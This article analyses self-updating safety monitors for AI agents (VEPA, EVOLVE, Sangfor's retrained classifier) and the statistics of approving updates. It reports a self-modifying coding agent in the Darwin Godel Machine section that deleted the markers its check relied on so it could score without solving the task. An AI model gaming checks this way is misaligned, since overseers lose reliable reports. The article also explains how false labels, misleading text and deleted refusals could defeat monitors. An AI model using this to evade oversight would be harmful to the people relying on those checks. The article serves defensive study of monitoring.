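*VEPA* rejects every policy that contains a conflict, but it only penalises regressions. For each update, a language model receives the stored failures, the stored correct cases and the current rules, and proposes up to 30 patches that add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules. A verifier program rejects any patch that is malformed or leaves a conflict in the rules. When it finds a conflict, it returns an event on which the two rules disagree. VEPA then computes two F1 scores for each remaining patch, one on the failures and one on the cases that the old policy decided correctly, and picks the patch whose lower score is the highest.

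If one proposal scores 0.6 on the failures and 1.0 on the old successes, and another scores 0.8 on both, VEPA picks the second, even though it breaks cases that used to work. VEPA can hardly ever keep the old policy, because that policy by definition scores 0 on its own failures.

### One update at the office

Suppose the company's event format records each file's folder and label and the recipient's group, and that two rules are active:

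- Rule A: if the file is labelled confidential and the recipient is an outsider, refuse.
- Rule B: if the file is an unlabelled finance file and the recipient is an auditor, allow.

The agent now attaches the unlabelled price list to an email for the supplier. The event-parsing model records an unlabelled finance file and a supplier. Neither rule matches, so the fallback lets the email through. An employee reports the leak, and the event enters the archive with the label "refuse".

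The model proposes Rule C, which refuses to send finance files to outsiders. The verifier rejects the patch because an unlabelled finance file addressed to an auditor would match both Rule B and Rule C. The model receives this event as feedback and narrows Rule C to outsiders other than auditors. The new policy has no conflicts, refuses the price list, and still allows the stored emails to the auditors, so VEPA adopts it.

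The conflict check prevented the false positive on emails to the auditors only because Rule B already existed. If the fallback had been allowing those emails instead, the first draft of Rule C would not have conflicted with any rule. A stored email to the auditors would have lowered the draft's score on the failures, but it would not have counted as a regression because no rule had decided it.

### When a rule gains authority

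Rule C cannot decide anything when it is first adopted. VEPA first compares the rule with every labelled event that it matches and estimates its error rate. Under the same uniform prior, the error rate follows Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *s*), where *c* is the number of contradicting cases and *s* the number of supporting cases. The rule becomes active when the median of this distribution is at most 5%, and loses its authority if later contradictions raise the median above 5%. Without contradictions the median is 1 − 0.5^(1/(*s*+1)), so activation takes 13 supporting cases. It takes about 32 with one contradiction and about 51 with two.

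| Supporting cases, none contradicting | LiSA's lower bound on accuracy | VEPA's median error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 6.1% |
| 13 | 0.81 | 4.8% |
| 58 | 0.95 | 1.2% |

A median is a lenient standard. After 13 supporting cases, the probability that the rule's true error rate exceeds 5% is still 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. Reducing that probability to 5% would take 58 cases, the same number at which LiSA's bound reaches 0.95. *VEPA* uses the median so that the policy can grow when labels are scarce.

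Even 13 cases can take a long time to collect. Rule C has one case, so it needs 12 more labelled emails that carry finance files to outsiders. Until then, the fallback handles such emails and may repeat the leak. VEPA allows different thresholds for rules that refuse and rules that allow. If a mistaken refusal only delays an email, the company could require less evidence to activate a rule that refuses than one that allows.

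The count is also too favourable to new rules, because the cases that support a rule include the ones the model used to write it. *VEPA* acknowledges this and suggests counting only cases held back from the model, or only feedback that arrives after the rule exists. Either change would slow activation further. The estimate also applies to one rule at one moment and doesn't cover the errors that accumulate over many updates.

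### How VEPA performed

In VEPA's tests, the monitor judged recorded agent actions in batches. It received labels for half of each batch and updated its rules before the next. For the events that its active rules decided, VEPA scored an F1 of 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, ahead of the best alternative by 0.02 and 0.09. By the last round the rules decided about 80% of events in ASSEBench-Safety, 88% in ATBench and 89% in ASSEBench-Security, which covers attacks such as data theft.

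The two F1 scores suggest that the rules were wrong far more often than their evidence implied. Both benchmarks contain roughly as many safe cases as unsafe ones, so scores of 0.81 and 0.76 mean that about a fifth to a quarter of decisions were wrong. The threshold is meant to admit only rules with an error rate of around 5% or less. Some of the gap may come from early rounds, which count towards the final score, and some from using the same cases to write and approve a rule.

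Comparing the monitors only on events that VEPA's rules covered could also have favoured VEPA, if those were the easier cases. But VEPA still scored highest in a further test that included every event and sent those without a matching rule to a language-model fallback.

On a stream that mixed all three benchmarks, VEPA scored 0.86 and LiSA scored 0.80. VEPA's updates turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into errors, compared with 8.5% for LiSA. VEPA's rate was the lowest of the five monitors tested, but a company with strict limits on regressions would still need a further check before accepting its updates.

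Removing the verifier lowered the F1 on the mixed stream by 0.13, and removing the evidence threshold lowered it by 0.03. This comparison had no fallback and counted every abstention as an error. The threshold causes abstentions by keeping rules inactive, so its small benefit is more impressive than it looks. The loss from removing the verifier is harder to interpret because the verifier rejects both malformed and conflicting rules, and the test does not separate the two effects.

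### Feedback that is wrong

LiSA's evidence threshold limited the drop in score when some of the labels were false. In one test, the team flipped each reported label with a probability of 20%. The average score fell from 0.962 to 0.917 with the threshold, and to 0.854 without it. A simpler threshold, which used the share of supporting cases and ignored their number, gave 0.883. A rule supported by a single false report passes the simpler threshold, whereas LiSA's bound requires more reports.

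VEPA's team flipped 10% of the labels in the mixed stream. VEPA scored 0.81, LiSA scored 0.76, and AGrail, a monitor that maintains its own safety checklist, scored 0.77.

Counting reports protects best against random errors. If each label has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that 13 given labels are all false is one in ten trillion. But reports from an attacker, or from employees who share a misunderstanding, are not independent. Thirteen consistent false reports about one narrow kind of email are enough to activate a rule that allows it, as long as no honest report contradicts them and no refusal blocks the rule. If one honest report contradicts them, it takes about 32 false reports.

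In a test described in an appendix to *VEPA*, the team corrupted 10% of the observed labels, all in cases of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. VEPA's F1 still rose from 0.68 to 0.83 over the stream. The best alternative reached 0.81 and LiSA about 0.78.

However, that score averages over all kinds of cases. An attacker who falsifies labels about prompt injection wants the monitor to allow prompt injections, and if the monitor had learned to do so, good decisions about other risks could have hidden the damage. A company would need the miss rate for the targeted category, with and without the false labels. The test also left in place many correct labels that contradicted the false ones. An attacker might avoid this by choosing a kind of email that nobody else reports on.

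### Where the guarantee starts

VEPA guarantees that, for any given typed event, the active rules never contradict each other and always produce the same decision. The guarantee does not cover the earlier step, in which a language model fills in the event's fields. If the agent pastes the price list into the body of an email and the parsing model records the text as an ordinary message, Rule C does not match and the prices are sent, even though the rule is correct and the program executed it correctly. An attacker can also write text meant to mislead the parsing model.

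Missing information can also do harm. When the parsing model cannot determine a value, it enters "unknown", which the rules treat like any other value. A rule that allows an email if the recipient is neither a supplier nor a customer therefore also allows it if the recipient is unknown. The verifier accepts such a rule unless it conflicts with another one. To prevent this, *VEPA* instructs the rule writer to exclude "unknown" explicitly, which again depends on a language model following instructions.

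A second model could check the first one's parsing. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of how well this might work, based on a related task. A language model compared formal access rules with the sentences they were translated from, and it found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted. It did worse on the most common naturally occurring error, in which the translation left out the whole rule, so the model had nothing to judge. Fixed checks caught many of those cases.

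It would be safer for the office to take fields such as the recipient's address and the file's folder directly from the mail server and file system, and to use the parsing model only for questions of meaning.

The event format limits what VEPA can learn. If the format had no value that represented auditors, no rule could deny finance files to suppliers but allow them for auditors, however many reports arrived. The format stays fixed during use, so a person has to extend it.

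The guarantee also excludes the fallback, which in VEPA's tests was a language model. In the last round, the model still decided 11% to 20% of events. No established rule describes these events, so they probably include many of the new attacks that a self-changing monitor is meant to handle.

### A patch that deletes a needed refusal

A policy without conflicts can still be wrong. Suppose Rule A keeps blocking contracts labelled "confidential" that customers have to sign. Staff report each blocked contract as a mistake, and the model proposes a patch that deletes Rule A. Removing a rule cannot create a conflict among the rules that remain, so the verifier accepts the patch. The monitor loses its oldest protection, and every labelled file now depends on the fallback.

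The evidence threshold does not help, because it applies only to rules about to become active. VEPA requires 13 cases before it adds a refusal, but it can remove one without any evidence, and the removal takes effect immediately.

The regression score might reveal the problem if the archive contains labelled files that Rule A correctly refused, because the new policy abstains on them and loses points. But if the archive contains forty blocked contracts and two attempted leaks, a patch that fixes the contracts can still outscore the old policy. And if nobody labelled Rule A's correct refusals because the rule worked so well, the archive contains no evidence in its favour.

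*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies a firm limit on regressions, which is stricter than a score, to rules that agents write for themselves. Its gate replays recorded sessions with the new rule and rejects the rule if any measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session, whatever else improves. Of the 383 proposals the gate rejected after replay, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that prompted them but worsened a case that had worked before. Some of these 211 regressions may be due to chance, because an agent's results vary between runs even when its rules stay the same.

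This gate would stop the deletion of Rule A only if it replayed a session in which the rule mattered, but it replays at most two sessions chosen to protect earlier successes. Tayebati and colleagues therefore add a second check that replays the whole archive under all active rules. Neither check can detect damage to behaviour missing from the archive.

Comparing individual cases is a better check on an update than comparing overall scores. The monitor described by Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) in *Lattice* accepts an update whenever F1 on a test set does not fall. Suppose the set contains 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases. The old policy misses 10 harmful cases and blocks 20 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.857. An update that misses 15 and blocks 5 has an F1 of 0.895, so the monitor accepts it even though it misses 50% more harmful cases.

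Some checks need no record of past leaks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a formal policy will faithfully enforce any unsafe permission it contains, and recommends checking that every written requirement has at least one formal rule. If the company has a written requirement that confidential files must not go to outsiders, this check will show that the requirement has no rule as soon as the patch deletes Rule A. The check cannot protect a refusal that the monitor learned during use if nobody wrote it down.

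The company could also run the new policy in shadow, on live traffic but without enforcing its decisions. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) requires this step, followed by a limited rollout, before a new policy replaces the old one. The two policies would then disagree on the first labelled file addressed to an outsider, which the old policy refuses and the new one does not. This works if such an email arrives during the trial and a person reviews the disagreement. The simplest protection is to send every deletion of a refusal to a person, because the deletion loosens the policy and the proof covers updates that only tighten it.

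### Rules written as programs

Yang and colleagues' monitor, EVOLVE, stores what it learns as short Python programs called guardrail tools. Each tool takes the user's request and the agent's planned action and reports whether it detects a risk. When a language model judges that a request needs a tool, it writes one for the kind of risk involved. If the library already contains a similar tool, a further step merges the two. EVOLVE then runs the tool in an isolated environment or has a language model simulate the run.

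Before the tool is added to the library, an auditor checks it for logic errors and ten known types of security weakness, such as writing private data to a log file. If the tool fails, the auditor repairs it and checks it again, up to three times. EVOLVE discards tools that still fail.

The audit matters because code that detects risks can itself be unsafe. On average, more than 20% of the new tools that DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote contained one of the ten weaknesses, although the models were prompted to avoid them. In the worst combinations of model and subject, the share reached 50%.

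The auditor that Yang and colleagues describe as independent is the same language model that wrote the tool, working from a different prompt. The model also judges its own repairs and makes the final decision on whether the agent's action is safe. Different models make many of the same mistakes, and the overlap is likely to be greater when one model fills several roles. A company that wanted independence would need to use a different model, a conventional program for finding security flaws, or a person as the auditor.

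The best evidence that the audit removes weaknesses comes from human reviewers, who examined 360 tools from before the repairs and 360 from after, without knowing the model's verdicts. They found weaknesses in 86 of the first group (24%) and 26 of the second (7%). The model had missed 6 of those 26. So the audit improves the code's security, at least for the ten types of weakness listed in the auditor's prompt.

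A tool can pass this audit and still work poorly. One published example is a tool that guards emails containing health or genetic data. The repaired version no longer exposes private data in a log, but its last check passes any email that merely contains a listed word, such as "encrypt", "secure" or "protected". The audit also does not rerun earlier cases after a merge, so a merged tool could miss something that the old one caught.

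The experiments also do not show whether the audit leads to better decisions, because the team never removed the auditor to measure its effect. EVOLVE had the highest F1 in all 12 combinations of three benchmarks and four language models, with scores between 0.87 and 0.92. When the team removed other parts of the system, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.64 without the step that analyses risks, and to 0.89 without the step that merges tools.

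In a separate test, the team froze the finished tool library and gave it to GPT-4o, which judged 252 records with 78% accuracy, compared with 63% without the tools. Almost all of the gain came from fewer false positives. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged 91 of the 97 harmless records without the tools and 53 with them, which is still more than half.

EVOLVE had built the library from these same records, so the result does not show how the tools would handle new cases. The full system had reached 94% accuracy on the same records, so much of its accuracy seems to come from analysing each case afresh and from the auditor's final verdict, and less from the stored tools. Yang and colleagues report that the auditing prompts used for that verdict agreed with human experts in 80% to 83% of 450 cases.

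## Records from systems in use

A benchmark supplies a monitor with labelled failures on a schedule, but in commercial use a person or system must first notice each failure. Sangfor Technologies, in Shenzhen, sells a monitor that screens requests to its clients' language models and the models' answers. Since April 2026 the company has updated this monitor mainly through a largely automatic process, which Ming helped develop as an intern there.

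The monitor is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It labels each conversation as harmful or harmless and gives a category and a reason. Each update retrains its weights, so the evidence for the update is a set of test scores.

### How a failure becomes an update

Sangfor's process deals with two kinds of failure. In the first, an attacker disguises a familiar kind of harmful request, for example by asking in classical Chinese how to make explosives. In the second, the text looks ordinary, but the monitor has never learned that its content is harmful, as with advice to switch on an extractor fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas.

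Sangfor's security staff collect new ways of disguising harmful requests from research papers, online forums, client reports and exercises in which they attack their own product. Clients report most of the new categories of harm. One bank, for example, noticed that the monitor was letting through requests for help with gambling.

Software also searches the live traffic for unfamiliar topics. It turns each conversation *x* into a list of numbers *φ*(*x*) that represents its meaning, and finds the ten conversations *x′* in the training data that are closest to it. The novelty score is the average distance to those ten:

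*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ (1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x′*))).

The cosine is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings, so a familiar conversation scores close to 0. The software also scores the training examples against one another. It keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples and sorts these conversations into groups. When a group reaches 30 conversations, the staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise.

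The minimum of 30 filters out oddities but delays the discovery of rare harms. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would take about three million conversations to reach 30 cases. The leaked price list in the office example would never reach 30, so the company would still depend on an employee's report. Ming does not report how many threats the software found before a person did.

People take part at two points. First, the security staff confirm the failure and describe it, with at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Ming's team kept this step deliberately, to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data. People then step in again only if the process fails twice on the same threat. (Ming also mentions a release review, but not who carries it out or what it covers.)

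After the staff confirm a threat, language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new disguise, a model works out rewriting rules from the staff's examples and applies them to plain requests whose labels Sangfor already knows. It disguises harmless requests too, so that the monitor does not learn to refuse everything in classical Chinese. For a new category, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones, such as correct safety advice about gas leaks. Another model then checks every label against the staff's description.

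The deployed monitor helps choose which examples to keep. It judges each one eight times, and an example counts as hard if the monitor gets it wrong at least once or has an average confidence of 0.8 or less. The process keeps all the hard examples and a sample of the easy ones, sampling at a higher rate from the label the monitor already handles better.

On a new threat, a monitor tends either to miss many harmful requests or to flag many harmless ones. The original version caught only 42.58% of the harmful gambling requests. With role-play, where the user asks the model to adopt a character, it caught 97.38% of the harmful requests but also flagged 66.87% of the harmless ones. The role-play update therefore had to loosen the policy, so a proof about updates that only tighten it could not have covered this one.

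Ming's team tested the selection on these two threats. Training on the hard examples alone lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points out of 100. Training on all 4,000 examples worked about as well as training on the selection. For gambling, the full set scored 97.32 and the selection scored 98.61, while the role-play scores were almost identical. The main benefit of the selection is therefore a smaller training set, which saves time because every later round reuses the same examples.

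Each round trains a fresh copy of the base model on the accumulated data. (An overview passage in the paper describes training as starting from the deployed version, but the detailed method and the experimental settings both specify the base model.) If an update turns out badly, Sangfor can return to the previous version, and the next round's model inherits no weights from the bad one. This avoids the problem with undoing changes that *Layered Mutability* reported.

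The deployed version still influences its successor because it determines which examples count as hard. If Sangfor found a fault several rounds late, it would also have to check the training data that the faulty version helped select.

### The deployment rule

After training, a program measures the new version's F1 on the new threat. It also tests the new version on every earlier threat and records the largest drop in F1 from the deployed version. The next step depends on these two numbers.

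| F1 on the new threat | Largest fall on an earlier threat | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Any | Write new training data |
| At least 95 | At most 5 points | Deploy |
| Any other result | | Further training, then test again |

The further training uses reinforcement learning on all the accumulated examples. It penalises the monitor more for missing a harmful case than for blocking a harmless one.

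The minimum-score rule held back two of the six updates for which Ming gives full results. The version for classical Chinese scored 92.65 at first, and the one for role-play scored 93.46. Sangfor deployed them after further training raised their scores to 96.65 and 98.44.

Allowing F1 to fall by 5 points is generous. The gambling test set contains 357 harmful and 399 harmless requests. After its update, the monitor missed about 4 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 6 of the harmless ones. If a later version kept those 6 false alarms but missed 37 harmful requests, its miss rate would rise from about 1% to about 10%, but the rule would permit this because F1 would fall by just under 5 points. The rule also compares each version only with the one before it, so the same allowance applies again in every round.

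The updates used little of this allowance. The largest fall on any earlier threat in a single round was 0.83 points, when the score for gambling dropped from 99.03 to 98.20. The record is better evidence for the training method than for the limit on earlier threats, which never came close to stopping an update.

The rule can't protect against threats that nobody has found yet. The further training that improved the role-play version also lowered its score on requests disguised as mathematical equations, from 73.19 to 68.67. This drop did not count under the rule because Sangfor had not yet added that disguise to its tests, but the next update dealt with the disguise.

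As Ming describes it, the rule does not include general benchmarks either. The team tracked six of them separately. On one, OpenAI's moderation test set, the gambling update lowered the score from 77.75 to 73.76, and the next update raised it to 76.95.

### Fifteen threats in two months

From April to June 2026, Sangfor identified 15 new threats that its monitor had to learn. The process handled 14 without help. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, and the security staff took over. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data were poor.

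Ming gives detailed results for six of the threats:

| Threat | F1 of the original version | F1 after the update | F1 of the last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| False claims about territory | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Mathematical disguise | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

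The monitor kept what it had learned through the later updates, which AdaptiveGuard's test with ten attacks in sequence did not establish.

General performance also held up. Scores on five of the six general benchmarks rose between the original and the last version, and the sixth fell by 0.24 points. Ming's team repeated the whole sequence with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Scores for all six threats again ended above 95, and no general benchmark score fell by more than 1.7 points from start to finish.

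An update took 16 hours, or 24 if it needed the further training. Staff had previously labelled data by hand and retrained several times, which took 40 to 90 hours, and they could handle three or four threats a month. Speed matters for safety because the old version, which is known to fail on the new threat, stays in use while Sangfor prepares its replacement.

Fourteen successes in 15 attempts is a small record. If the 15 threats were a random sample of those to come, the true success rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. The published sequence also has only six updates, so it does not show how well the monitor retained what it had learned about early threats over all 14 updates.

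### What the scores leave out

Success in this record means a new version passed Sangfor's tests. Ming does not report the rates of misses or false alarms in live traffic after an update, and readers cannot work them out from the test scores.

The set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful texts and 56 harmless ones. The original version of the monitor scored 60.96 on it, worse than the 82 it would have scored by flagging everything. The last version scored 99.22, which implies one or two false alarms. With only 56 harmless texts, two false alarms would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 11%.

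Ming's team also tested the last version on attacks they reproduced from published research, to find out whether it had learned more than Sangfor's own examples. Its F1 scores were 94.03 on classical Chinese, 97.08 on role-play and 92.36 on mathematical disguise. These sets contain no harmless requests, so only missed attacks lower the scores. If *R* is the share of attacks that the monitor catches, F1 on such a set is 2*R*/(1 + *R*). A score of 92.36 therefore means the monitor caught 85.8% of the attacks and missed 71 out of 500. This shows learning beyond Sangfor's own traffic, but a miss rate of 14% is much higher than a reader might expect from the F1 score.

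Harm is rare in real traffic, which matters here as it did for AdaptiveGuard's detector. After the gambling update, the monitor caught 98.88% of the harmful requests in its test set and flagged 1.50% of the harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, and its F1 would be about 12 instead of 98.61. Both figures are probably higher in practice, because Sangfor chose harmless test requests that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. Calculating them would require measuring false alarms on ordinary traffic.

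Some of the scores may also be slightly too high because Ming's team appears to have used the same test sets for the deployment decisions and the published results. If a process can retrain after a failed test and try again, its final score is partly luck. An independent evaluator with fresh cases could settle this, but Ming's team is not independent of Sangfor, which employs two of the co-authors. The team has published nine of its test sets, so others can check the measurements but not the account of what happened in production.

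The process handles only single requests and single exchanges, because Sangfor's clients mostly use their models that way. An office agent may read a file, summarise it and send the summary an hour later, and each step may look harmless even if the whole sequence is harmful. Sangfor's record provides little evidence of how well retraining would work for a monitor that has to judge the whole sequence.

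### Harms that look like ordinary text

The count of 15 includes only threats that somebody noticed. A monitor can miss threats, as happened when Ming's team ran AdaptiveGuard on the same six. AdaptiveGuard retrains only when its novelty detector flags a request. The detector recognised nearly all the disguised attacks in tests by Yang and colleagues, but it never triggered an update for the false claims about territory or the dangerous safety advice. AdaptiveGuard's scores on these two threats stayed at 18.80 and 70.05.

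One of the territorial examples is a question about whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing now use Korean chili paste, given that the city belongs to South Korea. Chongqing is in China, but the wording is not unusual enough to trigger the detector.

Yang and colleagues designed AdaptiveGuard for disguised attacks and treated ordinary language as familiar, so these failures lie outside what they had tested. The detector did flag requests for help with gambling, which also use plain language, perhaps because the vocabulary of betting is distinctive. For the four threats it detected, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. Ming's team trained AdaptiveGuard on all the examples of these threats, so its scores on them are probably better than if it had trained only on those it flagged.

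The same limit applies to any monitor that, like *GuardrailAgent*, has to notice its own failures. If its detector finds a share *q* of the failures, the recorded failure rate is *q* times the true one. For harms that the detector cannot recognise, *q* is zero, so the log records no failures, just as it would if the monitor had made none.

To find the other failures, people have to review traffic that the monitor allowed and its detector did not select. The simplest method is to review a random sample, but this takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If the monitor was wrong to allow one in 10,000 of the conversations it allowed, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one such failure. A company can look for rare failures with less work by creating test cases. The office could regularly have its agent try to send an invented, unlabeled price list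 to an outside address that the company controls, and record whether the monitor stops it.

### Removing the evidence that a check needs

Even a well-designed test can fail if the system it tests produces the evidence. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own software. In one experiment, researchers tried to stop the agent from reporting tool use that had not happened. One version of the agent removed the markers that the check relied on, although its instructions forbade this, and scored highly without solving the problem.

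The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agent, and the agent did not alter it. Hiding it helped, since such cheating was more frequent when the agent could read the program. But the check still depended on records that the agent controlled.

The fixed core therefore has to protect the software that writes the log as well as the log itself. In the office, the mail server should keep the list of sent emails, because an update to the monitor could change what the monitor logs. The gate should also treat missing records as a failure. If the mail server has sent 500 emails and the monitor's log contains decisions on only 430 of them, the gate should reject the update even if all 430 decisions were correct.

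Changes to record-keeping are sometimes useful, however. In the same experiment, another line of versions first improved the records of tool use, which made false reports easier to detect, and then reduced the false reports without cheating. A company that bans all such changes would lose these improvements. It could instead let the monitor propose changes, have a person install them, and keep the old records running alongside the new ones for comparison.

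### An adaptive controller that missed its warning signal

A warning signal can also disappear without anyone removing it. This happened on the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. One of the three X-15s had a controller that adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly it moved the control surfaces to correct an error. The gain has to be high in thin air, where the surfaces have little effect, but the same gain makes the aircraft oscillate in denser air.

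Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller found the right gain by raising it until it detected the first signs of oscillation and then lowering it. The controller relied on the absence of oscillation as evidence that a higher gain was safe.

That evidence was sometimes false. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes two flights on which large signals exceeded the electronics' range and masked the oscillation. The gain rose above the safe level, and the pilots briefly lost control of the aircraft's roll.

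On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr trace the accident to a motor in an onboard experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions. The motor caused an electrical disturbance, and the aircraft later drifted off its heading and went into a spin. Adams recovered from the spin after about half a minute. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up. Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to these oscillations, but also criticise the ground controllers for not ending the mission when they saw signs of trouble.

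Dydek and colleagues offer a different explanation based on a simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and the controller could not compensate for it. But they had no flight recordings, and their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. Barshi and colleagues used data the aircraft had transmitted, so their account is better evidence about the final seconds.

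The controller had a fixed maximum gain, but NASA found that this maximum could be far too high for the flight conditions. A limit on a monitor's updates can fail in the same way. If a company tests a range of thresholds on internal mail and lets its monitor adjust the threshold within that range, the range may be unsafe once the agent starts writing to customers.

The aircraft's 64 flights without a fatal accident were also less reassuring than they looked, because by the formula for a perfect score they are consistent with a true fatal accident rate of up to 4.6% per flight. The two earlier losses of control were stronger evidence of danger than the successful flights were of safety. For a monitor, the equivalent is an email that should have been blocked but bounced because the address was wrong. The company should investigate that email as it would an actual leak.

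Barshi and colleagues conclude that Adams could probably have prevented the oscillations by switching off the adaptive controller. The evidence suggests that he forgot to switch it off while dealing with several malfunctions at once. A monitor's operators may be equally busy during an attack, so the fixed core should switch to the fallback automatically when a check fails.

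## Approving a long series of updates: statistics and change plans agreed in advance

An update gate that is reliable enough for one update may not be reliable enough for a long series. Suppose the office monitor proposes 50 updates in a year, all of them harmful, and each has a 5% chance of passing the gate's test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and on average 2.5 pass. Each harmful update that passes becomes part of the policy that later updates build on.

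A stricter test makes such accidents rarer, but it does not prevent losses the gate permits by design. Two policies rarely score exactly the same, so a gate usually tolerates a small drop. Sangfor's rule lets each update score up to 5 F1 points below the previous version, so F1 could fall from 95 to 65 in six updates without breaking the rule. All the drops Sangfor recorded were under one point.

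### Bio-creep

Medical statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where they call it bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial shows that a new drug is worse than an existing one by at most a small margin. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether bio-creep could also happen with medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting manufacturers install updates under rules agreed in advance, but had not specified the rules.

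The three statisticians judge each version of the software by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). For a monitor, these are the share of harmful cases it stops and the share of harmless cases it allows. An update from version *f* to version *f′* is acceptable if

*m*(*f′*) ≥ *m*(*f*) − *ε* for both measures, and *m*(*f′*) > *m*(*f*) for at least one,

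where *m* is the measure and *ε* is the non-inferiority margin.

Requiring a gain on one measure rules out updates that are slightly worse on both, but it does not rule out creep. Suppose the margin is 5 points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. The office monitor could decline in this way if it responded to complaints and leaks in turn and each fix did slightly more damage than the previous fix had repaired.

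Feng and colleagues simulated this pattern over 200 rounds with several approval rules. In another simulation, the candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between 10 rounds of decline and 10 of improvement. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times.

| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, mixed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
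| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing candidates with the latest version allowed creep of about seven points. Comparing them with the first version prevented creep but failed in the mixed simulation, where the first version was so poor that a candidate could beat it and still be much worse than the version in use.

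The fixed limits in the office example have the same weakness as a comparison with the first version. A monitor that must leak at most one confidential file in 1,000 cannot gradually exceed that limit. But if it currently leaks one in 10,000, it could come to leak ten times as many files and still pass every test.

### Limiting the number of bad approvals

The rule in the table's last row compares each candidate with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. Because it stops there, the gate can run each comparison at the full error level. A bad candidate gets through only if it passes, by chance, the first comparison it should fail.

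Over many rounds, some bad updates could be approved by chance, so the procedure limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of rounds. Testing a candidate uses up part of the permitted error, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 expected bad approvals per 15 rounds, which still allows about 2.7 expected bad approvals over 200 rounds.

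Feng and colleagues also designed a more permissive procedure, which limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements, so a manufacturer that delivers real improvements can take more risks. The procedure counts only versions that beat the previous record, because a manufacturer could inflate a count of all approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

Cautious approval rules delay good updates. When every candidate was four points better than the approved version, all the rules that allowed updates reached about 80% sensitivity by the end of 20 rounds. But average sensitivity over those rounds was 75.3% under the limit on bad approvals, 77.1% under comparison with the latest version, and 79.0% when the gate approved everything. In a monitor, this delay leaves a known leak open longer. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure of this kind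 can control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic procedure approve updates in between.

### When the cases change

These procedures assume the patients stay much the same. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions kept changing, the limit on bad approvals did not help. Average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% with no updates, because bad candidates at times looked better than the current version.

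Feng's *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) drops the assumption that the population stays constant. The cases may change from round to round, even in response to the software, as long as no candidate's average loss can differ by more than a fixed amount from its loss in recent rounds. The software may decline to decide, which counts as a fixed loss. The method combines approval strategies that range from cautious to optimistic and gives more weight to those that have done well so far. It guarantees that the average loss will not exceed the loss from declining every case by more than a small margin.

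In the office, a monitor that declines to decide holds the email for a person to read. The guarantee is therefore only that the monitor will do little worse than one that holds every email. It also requires a random sample of correctly labelled cases in every round, and a new kind of attack could raise the monitor's losses overnight by more than the method assumes.

### From proof to an error budget

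In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Nobody can produce such a proof for a system whose performance depends on noisy data, so Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a statistical test in their Statistical Gödel Machine (*SGM*).

The old and new versions run on the same *n* cases. On each case, the difference in their scores lies between −1 and 1. The gate accepts the update only if a lower confidence bound on the average improvement is above zero:

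*x̄* − √(2 ln(1/*δₖ*) / *n*) > 0.

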